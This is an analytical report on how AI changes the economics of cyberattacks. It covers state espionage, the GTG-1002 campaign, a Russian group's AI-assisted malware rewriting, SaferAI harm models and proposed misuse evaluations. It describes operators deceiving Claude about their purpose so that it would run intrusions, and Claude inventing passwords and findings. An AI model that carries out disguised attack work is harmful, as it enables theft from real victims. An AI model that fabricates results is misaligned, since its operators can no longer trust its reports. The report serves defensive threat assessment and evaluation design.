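Targets differ widely in value, which limits what extra operations bring in. Suppose the tenth most important target is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. A leading power's agency with staff for 100 operations attacks the top 100. If AI lets the same people run 156, as in the earlier example of a state team, the total value of what they collect rises by only about 9%. A weaker state that goes from five operations to eight gains 19%, because it still has important targets left to attack. If all targets were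 equally valuable, the gains would be 56% and 60%. In both cases, the leading power's 56 extra victims lose their data, even if the agency learns little from it.

| Attacker | Who pays | Main limits | Likely use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cyber powers | A large state budget | Operators, analysts, secrecy | Covering more of the target list |
| Less capable states | A small state budget | Few trained staff, few exploits | Work they used to buy or go without |
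| Contractors | Government clients | Staff, and what clients will pay | More results per employee |
| North Korea's revenue-seeking hackers | Their victims | Rich targets, laundering, training | More jobs and thefts per worker |

Whether states benefit when AI cuts their contractors' costs depends on competition between contractors. Chinese agencies paid i-Soon at least $10,000 for each email account. If competition halved that price, $1 million would buy up to 200 accounts instead of 100. If i-Soon could keep charging the old price, it would keep the savings and the state would gain nothing.

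North Korea also spies, but many of its hackers work to raise money, so their economics are more like a criminal gang's. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than all the ransoms Chainalysis counted that year combined. Few targets hold that much, and someone still has to launder the proceeds, so faster hacking might not bring in much more money.

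AI may help more with North Korea's other business, in which its workers pose as foreign programmers to get remote jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them apparently couldn't write code or professional English without Claude, and that the government's capacity to train workers had previously limited the scheme. If AI lets a worker hold three jobs instead of one, that worker brings in three salaries.

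### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a state using AI for espionage is GTG-1002, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

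Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress under oath that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Some press reports, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, describe all 30 targets as breached.

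The group had built a program that divided each operation into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude Code, and tracked the results. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Nearly all the hacking tools it used were ordinary open-source software.

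People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, approved the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

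Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The bottleneck formula implies that the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations if Claude's part had taken no time. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people without Claude.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to spend time checking its claims. After some of the break-ins, they seem to have handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying, so the campaign may have created more work for people whom Claude did not replace.

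Guru and colleagues later found that the group's 30 techniques, across 13 of the 14 stages in MITRE's catalogue, resembled those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. This is consistent with the group using AI to save labour on familiar methods.

### The critics

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that defenders can search for in their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with technology firms and research labs, and Graham told Congress much the same. That helps the recipients protect themselves, but it doesn't let outsiders check the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according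 to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

A more important objection for the economics is that ordinary automation might have carried out much of the operation. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

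If people would otherwise do everything by hand and Claude does 85% of the work, the same staff can handle 6.7 times as many targets. If scripts already did half of the work, they can handle only 3.3 times as many, which would still be a large gain.

The 80–90% figure also leaves out the work of building the program, which Klein called the hardest part. Suppose this took one person a year, or 1,800 hours, and that Claude cut the human work per target from 100 hours to 15. With 30 targets, building the program adds 60 hours per target, so the group gets through only 1.3 times as many targets per hour of work as before. With 300 targets, it adds six hours per target, and the group gets through 4.8 times as many. A state that can reuse such a program for years benefits much more than one that has to rebuild it whenever a provider bans its accounts.

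Critics also wondered why Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the models they could run privately. Other state-linked hackers have since used Claude, and they probably didn't all want publicity.

None of the critics showed that the campaign didn't happen. Later cases also make Anthropic's account more believable, including the November 2026 attack in which hackers with suspected links to China used AI agents against a university. The share of the work that Claude did is much less certain.

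### Whether states already have all they need

Carlini and colleagues left states out of their 2025 analysis because governments could already afford sophisticated attacks. But GTG-1002 suggests that even a well-resourced state lacks the staff to cover all its targets.

A Russian case is stronger evidence because the group was well equipped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that it links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had its own malware for Windows and phones, and it used AI at every stage of its operations. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach hotel guests.

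Claude also helped the group organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. A service with all the operators and analysts it wanted would have had less reason to delegate so much of this work. But Anthropic's records can't show how much the group would have stolen without AI.

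The 2025 view also predates models that find and exploit flaws at close to expert level. According to Anthropic, two things have historically limited cyber operations: the supply of working exploits and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. AI now eases both limits. A group of Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha had Claude search network appliance software for flaws around the clock, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used generally available models, not the more capable Mythos class.

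At least two of the Changsha operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They were probably closer to contractors, or would-be contractors, than to career intelligence officers. Their AI agents worked day and night and scouted about 50 organisations around the world, but the operators concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China, which suggests that their own attention was still limited.

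The main drawback of AI for a state is the loss of secrecy, because a company that hosts a model can see an attacker's targets, tools and working hours. GTG-1002's operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which was one of the clues that led Anthropic to suspect a government. Anthropic detected them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack, then alerted victims and the authorities. Detection is worse for an agency than for a criminal with a banned account, because the agency may lose access to victims' networks that it hoped to keep for years.

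Mistakes can also give an operation away. The security company Volexity concluded that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models, based partly on the group's "nonsensical decisions", The Stack reports. If each operation has a 1% chance of exposing servers that an agency uses for all of them, the chance of at least one exposure is 63% over 100 operations and 79% over 156. If AI's errors double the risk per operation, the chance over 156 operations rises to 96%.

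AI can reduce the damage that some kinds of exposure do to spies. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. When defenders learned to detect a tool, someone used to have to write a new one, but replacing it now takes much less work. However, the group used Claude to do the rewriting, and Anthropic discovered the activity.

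An agency can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but it would have to buy the hardware and might have to use a less capable model. It could also use a hosted model to read public documents and a private one to carry out attacks. States had probably gained much more from AI by 2026 than Carlini and colleagues expected, but their most secret operations probably gained the least.

### What British intelligence predicted

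The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts of which attackers would gain most from AI. In January 2024, its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* graded the uplift expected for attackers over two years. On the report's scale, plain "uplift" ranks between "moderate" and "significant".

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
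|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC thus expected the least skilled attackers to improve most at scouting and phishing, and the strongest states to be best placed for advanced uses. Its phishing forecast has held up fairly well, since AI has done most for fraudsters who had little labour of their own. Its forecast for moving through networks held up less well, as GTG-1002 had Claude do this work in September 2025, within the two-year forecast period. For low-skill attackers, the forecast of "none" was still nearly right in early 2026, when the FortiGate intruder repeatedly failed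 to move through networks, but agents have since helped novices go further.

The 2024 assessment assumed that advanced uses would require AI expertise and high-quality training data, such as a large collection of malware. It didn't account for states renting commercial models that already had most of the necessary skills.

In May 2025 NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and predicted that skilled attackers would automate changes to their malware. The last two predictions fit the record so far. People made the main decisions in GTG-1002, and the Russian group automated its malware much as predicted.

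The prediction about highly capable states looks weaker. According to Anthropic, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in spring 2026 to attack 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. GTG-1002, by comparison, had a handful of successes against about 30 targets.

Anthropic overstates the change when it concludes that intent, not sophistication, is now the main difference between state and non-state attackers. Political parties and their suppliers are probably easier to break into than large technology companies, and the hacktivist could choose any organisation that fitted the cause. The Russian group, however, wanted particular officials and drone makers, and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to reach them.

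The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the agency's projections to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale, without changing their goals much. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers' exploitation of flaws rise to match the number being discovered.

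The lack of a visible rise in state attacks is weak evidence that they haven't increased. Ransomware victims soon learn they have been attacked, but a ministry may take years to notice that it is being spied on. Attacks on infrastructure might show a change sooner. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about 75% of them. If AI let the same staff carry out 56% more operations and incidents rose in proportion, the NCSC would have to handle more than 80 extra state-linked incidents a year.

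### Whether less capable states gain most

A government with only a handful of trained hackers has the most obvious use for a model that can do the work of several more, and it has important targets that it has never had the staff to attack. Many governments could hire a few students, and the Changsha group's work suggests that a few students with a commercial model can run a research programme that would once have needed a specialist team.

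But such a government could already buy spyware or hire a contractor, so AI helps only if it improves on those options. The NCSC expects companies that sell hacking tools to build AI into their products, which could let weaker states benefit without learning to use AI themselves. They would still need people who can choose targets and understand the stolen documents. They are also less able to build a private model, so they may have to choose between a weaker open-source model and a hosted one whose owner might report them.

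We can't settle the question from public records. The state-linked cases that Anthropic and Google have described come mainly from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all had experienced hackers before AI. A small agency new to hacking could easily go unnoticed.

Less capable states plausibly gain most relative to their previous capability, while leading powers add more operations in total. If AI tripled a weak state's operations from 5 to 15 a year, it would add 10. A leading power that went from 100 to 156 would add 56, about as many as six such weak states combined.

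## Comparing the populations by expected harm

Expected harm puts the three populations in the same unit, the money that victims lose in an average year. For one kind of attack, it is

*number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success*

The four terms multiply, so doubling any one doubles the harm. AI could raise all four. Damage means what victims lose, including the cost of rebuilding their systems, so it can be high even if the attacker never gets paid.

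The nine attack models that place phishing at OC1 and espionage at OC5 are built on this formula. SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, published them in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the reasoning behind them. AI companies mostly measure what their AI can do. Those abilities are the source of the risk, but the harm also depends on who uses them, against whom, and what happens next.

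### Nine scenarios

SaferAI chose realistic scenarios that were mostly common in the past and are likely to change with AI. The last column of the table shows how expected harm changed when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025.

| Level | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments | Largest rise |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Rise |
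| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic to disrupt it | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Rise |
| OC5 | Theft of weapons designs from a defence contractor | Fall |

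Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The rise was largest for the least capable attackers, but among the rest, it did not consistently grow or shrink with skill.

These changes are relative to each scenario's own baseline, which is the harm without useful help from AI. For ransomware against smaller businesses, SaferAI estimated that about ten gangs, each with about ten members, carry out this exact type of attack. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay about $550,000. The yearly harm is therefore

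*10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million*

Recovery costs make up four-fifths of this total. If every victim refused to pay and the gangs kept attacking anyway, victims would still lose about $83 million a year.

Each step's baseline success rate also limits how much AI can add. Improving a step that already succeeds 90% of the time can raise the total by at most 11%, while improving one that succeeds half the time can double it. The numbers of gangs and attempts have no such ceiling, and the experts SaferAI consulted disagreed much more about these numbers than about the chances of success.

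### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. For each term, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They repeated this for five levels of AI ability. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts worked only on ransomware against smaller businesses.

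For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and someone who defends company networks. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

The human experts disagreed about whether AI would create new ransomware gangs. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting accepted, since LockBit had once asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, though victims might not take an unknown gang seriously. LockBit's later $777 programme suggests that getting accepted has become easier.

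They also said that AI might raise the gangs' average ability by helping the weaker ones, even if it did nothing for the best. But the weaker gangs may carry out few of the attacks, in which case their improvement would add little to the total harm.

### Why harm fell in two scenarios

The simulated experts thought 2025 AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is plausible, since the operators of GTG-1002 had to check findings that Claude had invented. But part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

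For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculated the average as

*(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 gangs but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, which gives an average of 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might also answer 10, but with a range of 5 to 15. The average is then 10, about a quarter lower, even though the expert predicted no fall. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI made spies or experienced gangs less dangerous, and Anthropic's records of state-linked hackers in 2026 suggest the opposite.

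Attempts per attacker were not the main source of change in any scenario, which is a more serious problem for the argument that AI helps affiliates by saving time. In the small-business ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely figure rose from 200 attempts a year to about 215 with the AI of 2025, and to about 250 with AI that could solve the hardest test tasks. Their stated reasons were that more attacks would attract the police and that people would still have to check AI's work. Several human experts expected AI to save much more time, because they considered the technical work the slowest part of an attack, but they too doubted that gangs would want to attack so much more often. An affiliate who could handle twice as many victims might use some of the time saved to work less.

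### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates of harm vary widely even for one scenario. Based on the simulated experts' answers, the yearly harm from ransomware against smaller businesses with the AI of 2025 ranges from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of roughly 200.

The human experts expected AI to increase harm in this scenario by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chances of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the simulated experts were equally cautious in every scenario, the ranking would stay the same. Nobody has checked this, because the other eight scenarios have no human estimates. The lack of a clear pattern across skill levels could be real, or errors in the estimates could be hiding a pattern.

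The experts also had to infer AI's effect on real attacks from its scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests whether AI can deceive people, though the largest rise was for phishing. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations, partly because some of the puzzles involve encryption.

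Other evidence supports the phishing result better than the benchmarks do. In the trial at a German university, AI personalisation more than doubled the click rate. *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, the cyber insurer Resilience's account of its claims in the first half of 2026, also describes AI making phishing and similar deception more effective. It reports no new class of losses from AI alone.

SaferAI's benchmark scores are now out of date. The best were 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from an OpenAI system based on the older o3 model. In 2026, AI models wrote working exploits for Chrome and hundreds for the Linux kernel, so SaferAI's second set of estimates, for AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, is probably a better guide to the present. Expected harm in that set was higher than with 2025 AI, and in the small-business ransomware scenario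 its most likely value nearly doubled, from $103 million to $196 million.

SaferAI assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards and that defenders would not improve their protection in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. SaferAI advises against basing decisions directly on the figures but considers them useful for comparing risks. They are most useful for showing which assumptions a comparison depends on, which a simpler example can also show.

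### When novices become as effective as affiliates

Suppose 10,000 novices each make 10 attempts a year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and costs the victim $20,000. Suppose also that 500 ransomware affiliates each make 20 attempts a year, and 5% succeed and cost the victim $500,000. Novices would then cause $2 million in losses a year and affiliates $250 million. These numbers are invented, and the gap between the groups matters more than the exact figures.

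| | Harm from novices | Harm from affiliates | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2 million | $250 million | – |
| Novices succeed three times as often | $6 million | $250 million | $4 million |
| Affiliates make 50% more attempts | $2 million | $375 million | $125 million |
| 5% of novices become as effective as affiliates | $1.9 million | $500 million | About $250 million |

Tripling novices' success is by far the largest relative gain, but it adds the least harm. Even if AI raised affiliates' attempts by only 8%, close to the simulated experts' estimate for 2025, that would add $20 million in harm, more than the novices' gain adds.

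Expected harm increases most when attackers move from one population to a more harmful one. A novice causes an average of $200 of harm a year and an affiliate $500,000, so eight novices who become as effective as affiliates add as much harm as tripling the success of all 10,000 novices. A trial could easily miss such novices, because if one in 20 became this effective, a trial with 39 novices using AI would include only about two of them.

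GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* mentions 10% as one possible threshold for a severe increase in cybercrime. In this example, tripling novices' success raises total harm by less than 2%, while about 50 new affiliates, or 0.5% of the novices, are enough to raise it by 10%.

Novices would have to improve in more than one way to become as effective as affiliates, however. An affiliate does 2,500 times as much harm as a novice because the affiliate makes twice as many attempts, succeeds 50 times as often per attempt and does 25 times as much damage per success. If AI gave 5% of novices the affiliates' success rate and nothing else, those novices would cause $5 million of harm, compared with $250 million if they matched affiliates in all three ways. AI that only helps people break into small, poorly protected organisations is therefore much less dangerous than AI that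 also lets them attack large ones.

Newcomers might also struggle to get paid, but that would limit their income more than the damage they do. Those who don't get paid might give up after a few attacks, but by then some victims would already have suffered most of the loss.

SaferAI looked for a related change, in which the same gangs or states move on to bigger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where AI mostly increased attacks on smaller businesses. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets than for small ones, especially with the most capable AI, but the number of successful attacks did not.

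The method works less well for people who start carrying out a type of attack they have never tried before. If no novice has ever attacked a nuclear fuel plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the number of new attackers directly, without past attacks as a guide.

### Rare attacks that averages hide

A few attacks have done more damage than years of ordinary crime. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread from computer to computer on their own and locked or destroyed data around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. At SaferAI's baseline rate, ransomware against smaller businesses would take almost a century to do as much damage as NotPetya.

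Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. The Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and within two months other attackers had built them into both worms. As in the example above, a capability moved from one of the world's strongest agencies to other attackers. Halstead and Righetti conclude that such "elite exploits", which work against widely used software without any action by the victim, are the main bottleneck for destructive worms.

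States carried out the recent major worm attacks, but many other people may be willing to release worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines, until better security made this too difficult. Criminal gangs have less reason to release a worm, since choosing their victims is a better way to earn money.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round, about a scenario in which anyone could download an AI model without safeguards that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The answers imply that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly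 tripled.

The experts and forecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but differed widely on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-tier attackers already were. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They didn't think the condition had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a model of that level without strong safeguards. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise predicts that the risk of system-wide damage will depend on who has access to the most advanced tools, along with computing power and economic incentives.

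A worm could do much more damage than NotPetya, which its makers had aimed at Ukraine. WannaCry contained a switch that let a researcher stop it after about seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate the worst case for both at around $100 billion. They reject simple extrapolations that reach trillions of dollars, because defenders would disconnect machines and a company that has already shut down loses less from each further infection. Security has improved since 2017, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

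Such attacks are hard to see in averages or yearly crime figures. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion attack is 1% a year. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, although the actual harm is zero in almost every year. If AI raises the chance to 3%, expected harm grows by $2 billion a year, but the chance of no such attack in the next ten years is still 74%, down from 90%.

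## Which misuse evaluations to run first

AI companies' safety rules mostly address rare disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, far below that threshold. Evaluators who look only for harm on that scale could miss AI that makes ordinary extortion much cheaper.

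### Whom the current thresholds describe

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company plans to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI set two for cyberattacks in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

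Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and restricts their use under other programmes.

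The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and leaves companies to define their own risk levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes risk levels for cyber offence.

| Rule | Attacker | Target | What counts as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
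| OpenAI, High | Any | Reasonably well-protected systems, or any with useful flaws | Removing bottlenecks to more attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Any | Many well-protected critical systems | Zero-days or new kinds of attack without human guidance |
| Google | Any | Any, if the impact is high | More expected harm, on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | – | – | No cyber threshold |
| EU code | Any, including newcomers | Includes critical infrastructure | Much lower barriers to entry, or much greater impact |

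All three companies specify the attacker when they discuss chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI refers to novices, Anthropic to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google to "low to medium resourced actors". None of them specifies the attacker for cyberattacks, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to do so in their threat scenarios.

The same ability can help one attacker a lot and another hardly at all. A model that finds and exploits flaws automatically could reach OpenAI's High threshold, which is meant for models that remove bottlenecks. It would remove a bottleneck for a spyware company that needs a steady supply of zero-days, but it would not reduce an affiliate's backlog of unused accesses.

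The companies also choose early baselines. OpenAI asks whether an outcome was possible with the tools available in, for example, 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These baselines work for measuring AI's total effect, but they don't show what a new model adds for attackers who already use last year's. A trial can measure both by giving one group no AI, another an older model and a third the new model.

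### What hacking puzzles leave out

The most common cyber evaluation is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Scores have risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

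These puzzles are cheap, easy to repeat and good for showing that a model has learned a technical skill. But the designer has already chosen the target and made sure it has a flaw. Finding the text proves that the attack worked, so the player doesn't have to check doubtful results. Usually nobody is defending the system, and the puzzle ends before the point where a real criminal would sort files or ask for money.

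If technical obstacles of this kind take up five of the 100 hours an affiliate spends on each victim, a model that solves them instantly lets the affiliate attack only about 5% more organisations, so the score could triple with little effect on crime.

The UK AI Security Institute also runs longer tests on simulated networks. One requires a model to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A test like this gives much better evidence about whether a model can carry out a whole break-in than a set of separate puzzles does.

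The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who could retry freely would need about three attempts per success, but in a defended network the first failure might end the attack. The test also gave the model a starting position and a goal, and ended when the model controlled the network. It therefore can't show how many victims one criminal could handle, or whether the criminal would get paid.

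The institute commissioned the RAND trial to test beginners separately. The two kinds of test measure AI working alone and inexperienced people using it as a chatbot. Neither measures experienced criminals using agents to attack more victims.

### Testing the expensive steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to choose better tests. Evaluators divide an attack into stages, identify which have traditionally taken the most time, skill or money, and ask whether AI could greatly reduce those requirements. They then test the model on these stages. Success at a task that already required few resources gets little weight, even if the task looks impressive.

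The researchers chose seven typical attack patterns using more than 12,000 records of AI involvement in cyber incidents, collected by Google's threat intelligence group. They also found that existing evaluations often neglected how attackers avoid discovery and keep their access. Such records are a good guide to what attackers have tried, but they may miss an expensive step that nobody has yet thought of giving to AI.

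After their trial with novices, Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommended concentrating on bottleneck tasks where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Which evaluations to run first depends on how long each stage of an attack takes and on how time savings at different stages reinforce one another. Suppose an affiliate spends 30 hours exploring a victim's network, 30 sorting files, 20 negotiating and 20 on everything else. The table assumes that AI does the work it takes over ten times faster.

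| What AI speeds up | Hours per victim | Victims in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.0 times |
| Exploring only | 73 | 1.4 times |
| Sorting only | 73 | 1.4 times |
| Negotiating only | 82 | 1.2 times |
| All three | 28 | 3.6 times |

An evaluator who tested the three stages separately and added up the gains would expect about twice as many victims. The true figure is 3.6 times as many, because each hour saved adds more victims when fewer hours of work remain. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize current benchmarks for measuring abilities in isolation and ignoring how they interact. Evaluators can avoid underestimating the combined gain by reporting the hours saved at each stage, which can be added up, and by testing the whole operation.

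The bottleneck also changes as models improve, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis. Once AI has cut the work to 28 hours, 20 of those hours go to choosing victims, laundering money and other tasks that seemed minor before.

### A trial for novices

Novices lack skill and often give up, so the best test of their gain is a human uplift study that measures how many attacks participants complete and how long they keep trying. Participants should have no professional experience, and the control group should have everything a beginner can already get, including ready-made tools.

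A trial could improve on RAND's by letting participants use agents and choose among, say, 50 simulated organisations with different levels of protection, so that they could abandon difficult ones as the FortiGate intruder did. Counting how many organisations each participant breaks into would also provide more information than a single pass or fail.

To measure persistence, researchers could let volunteers leave whenever they like and record how long they continue after a failure. Paying mostly by results would be more realistic than paying a flat fee for eight hours, which may keep volunteers working longer than a criminal who is earning nothing.

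The average result may hide the few novices who would add most to total harm. In the earlier example, total harm rose by 10% if one novice in 200 became as effective as an affiliate. A trial with 200 novices using AI would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such person. If a single novice completes a whole operation against a well-protected organisation, researchers should therefore treat it as a warning and recruit more people, even if the average has barely changed.

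Developers should run a cheaper test before any of these. Sperisen and colleagues gave an agent instructions that required no knowledge of cybersecurity, and it completed RAND's challenges for under $20. Developers can repeat such a test for every new model. If the agent fails even with repeated encouragement, an expensive trial with people is less urgent. If it succeeds, the trial can concentrate on what novices do after they gain access.

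### A whole operation for mid-tier groups

An affiliate already knows how to attack a company, so a test that measures only whether the attack succeeds could miss the gain from AI entirely. The useful metric is the money and staff hours spent per victim, from choosing an organisation to agreeing on a payment.

Researchers could build several fictional companies, each with a network, defenders, financial records and many invented files. Experienced penetration testers would work in small teams, and half of the teams would have AI. Each team would decide which companies to pursue, find the documents that matter and negotiate with someone playing the victim. Researchers would record the human time spent on each stage, the cost of AI, and the final payment. They would need to keep the test on isolated systems and publish the measurements without the working attack methods.

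Each team should have more victims than it can handle, because a test with one victim wouldn't show whether a tester can move on to another while the agent works unattended. A long queue of victims would also show whether teams start making expensive negotiating mistakes when they take on too much.

The trial could be fairly small. If the hours that testers need per victim typically differ from the average by about half, 20 testers working separately in each group would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in average hours of a little over a third. RAND's trial would have needed more than 100 novices per group for the same chance of detecting an 18-percentage-point gain in completion. Changes in time are easier to detect because every tester provides a number, including those who would have succeeded anyway.

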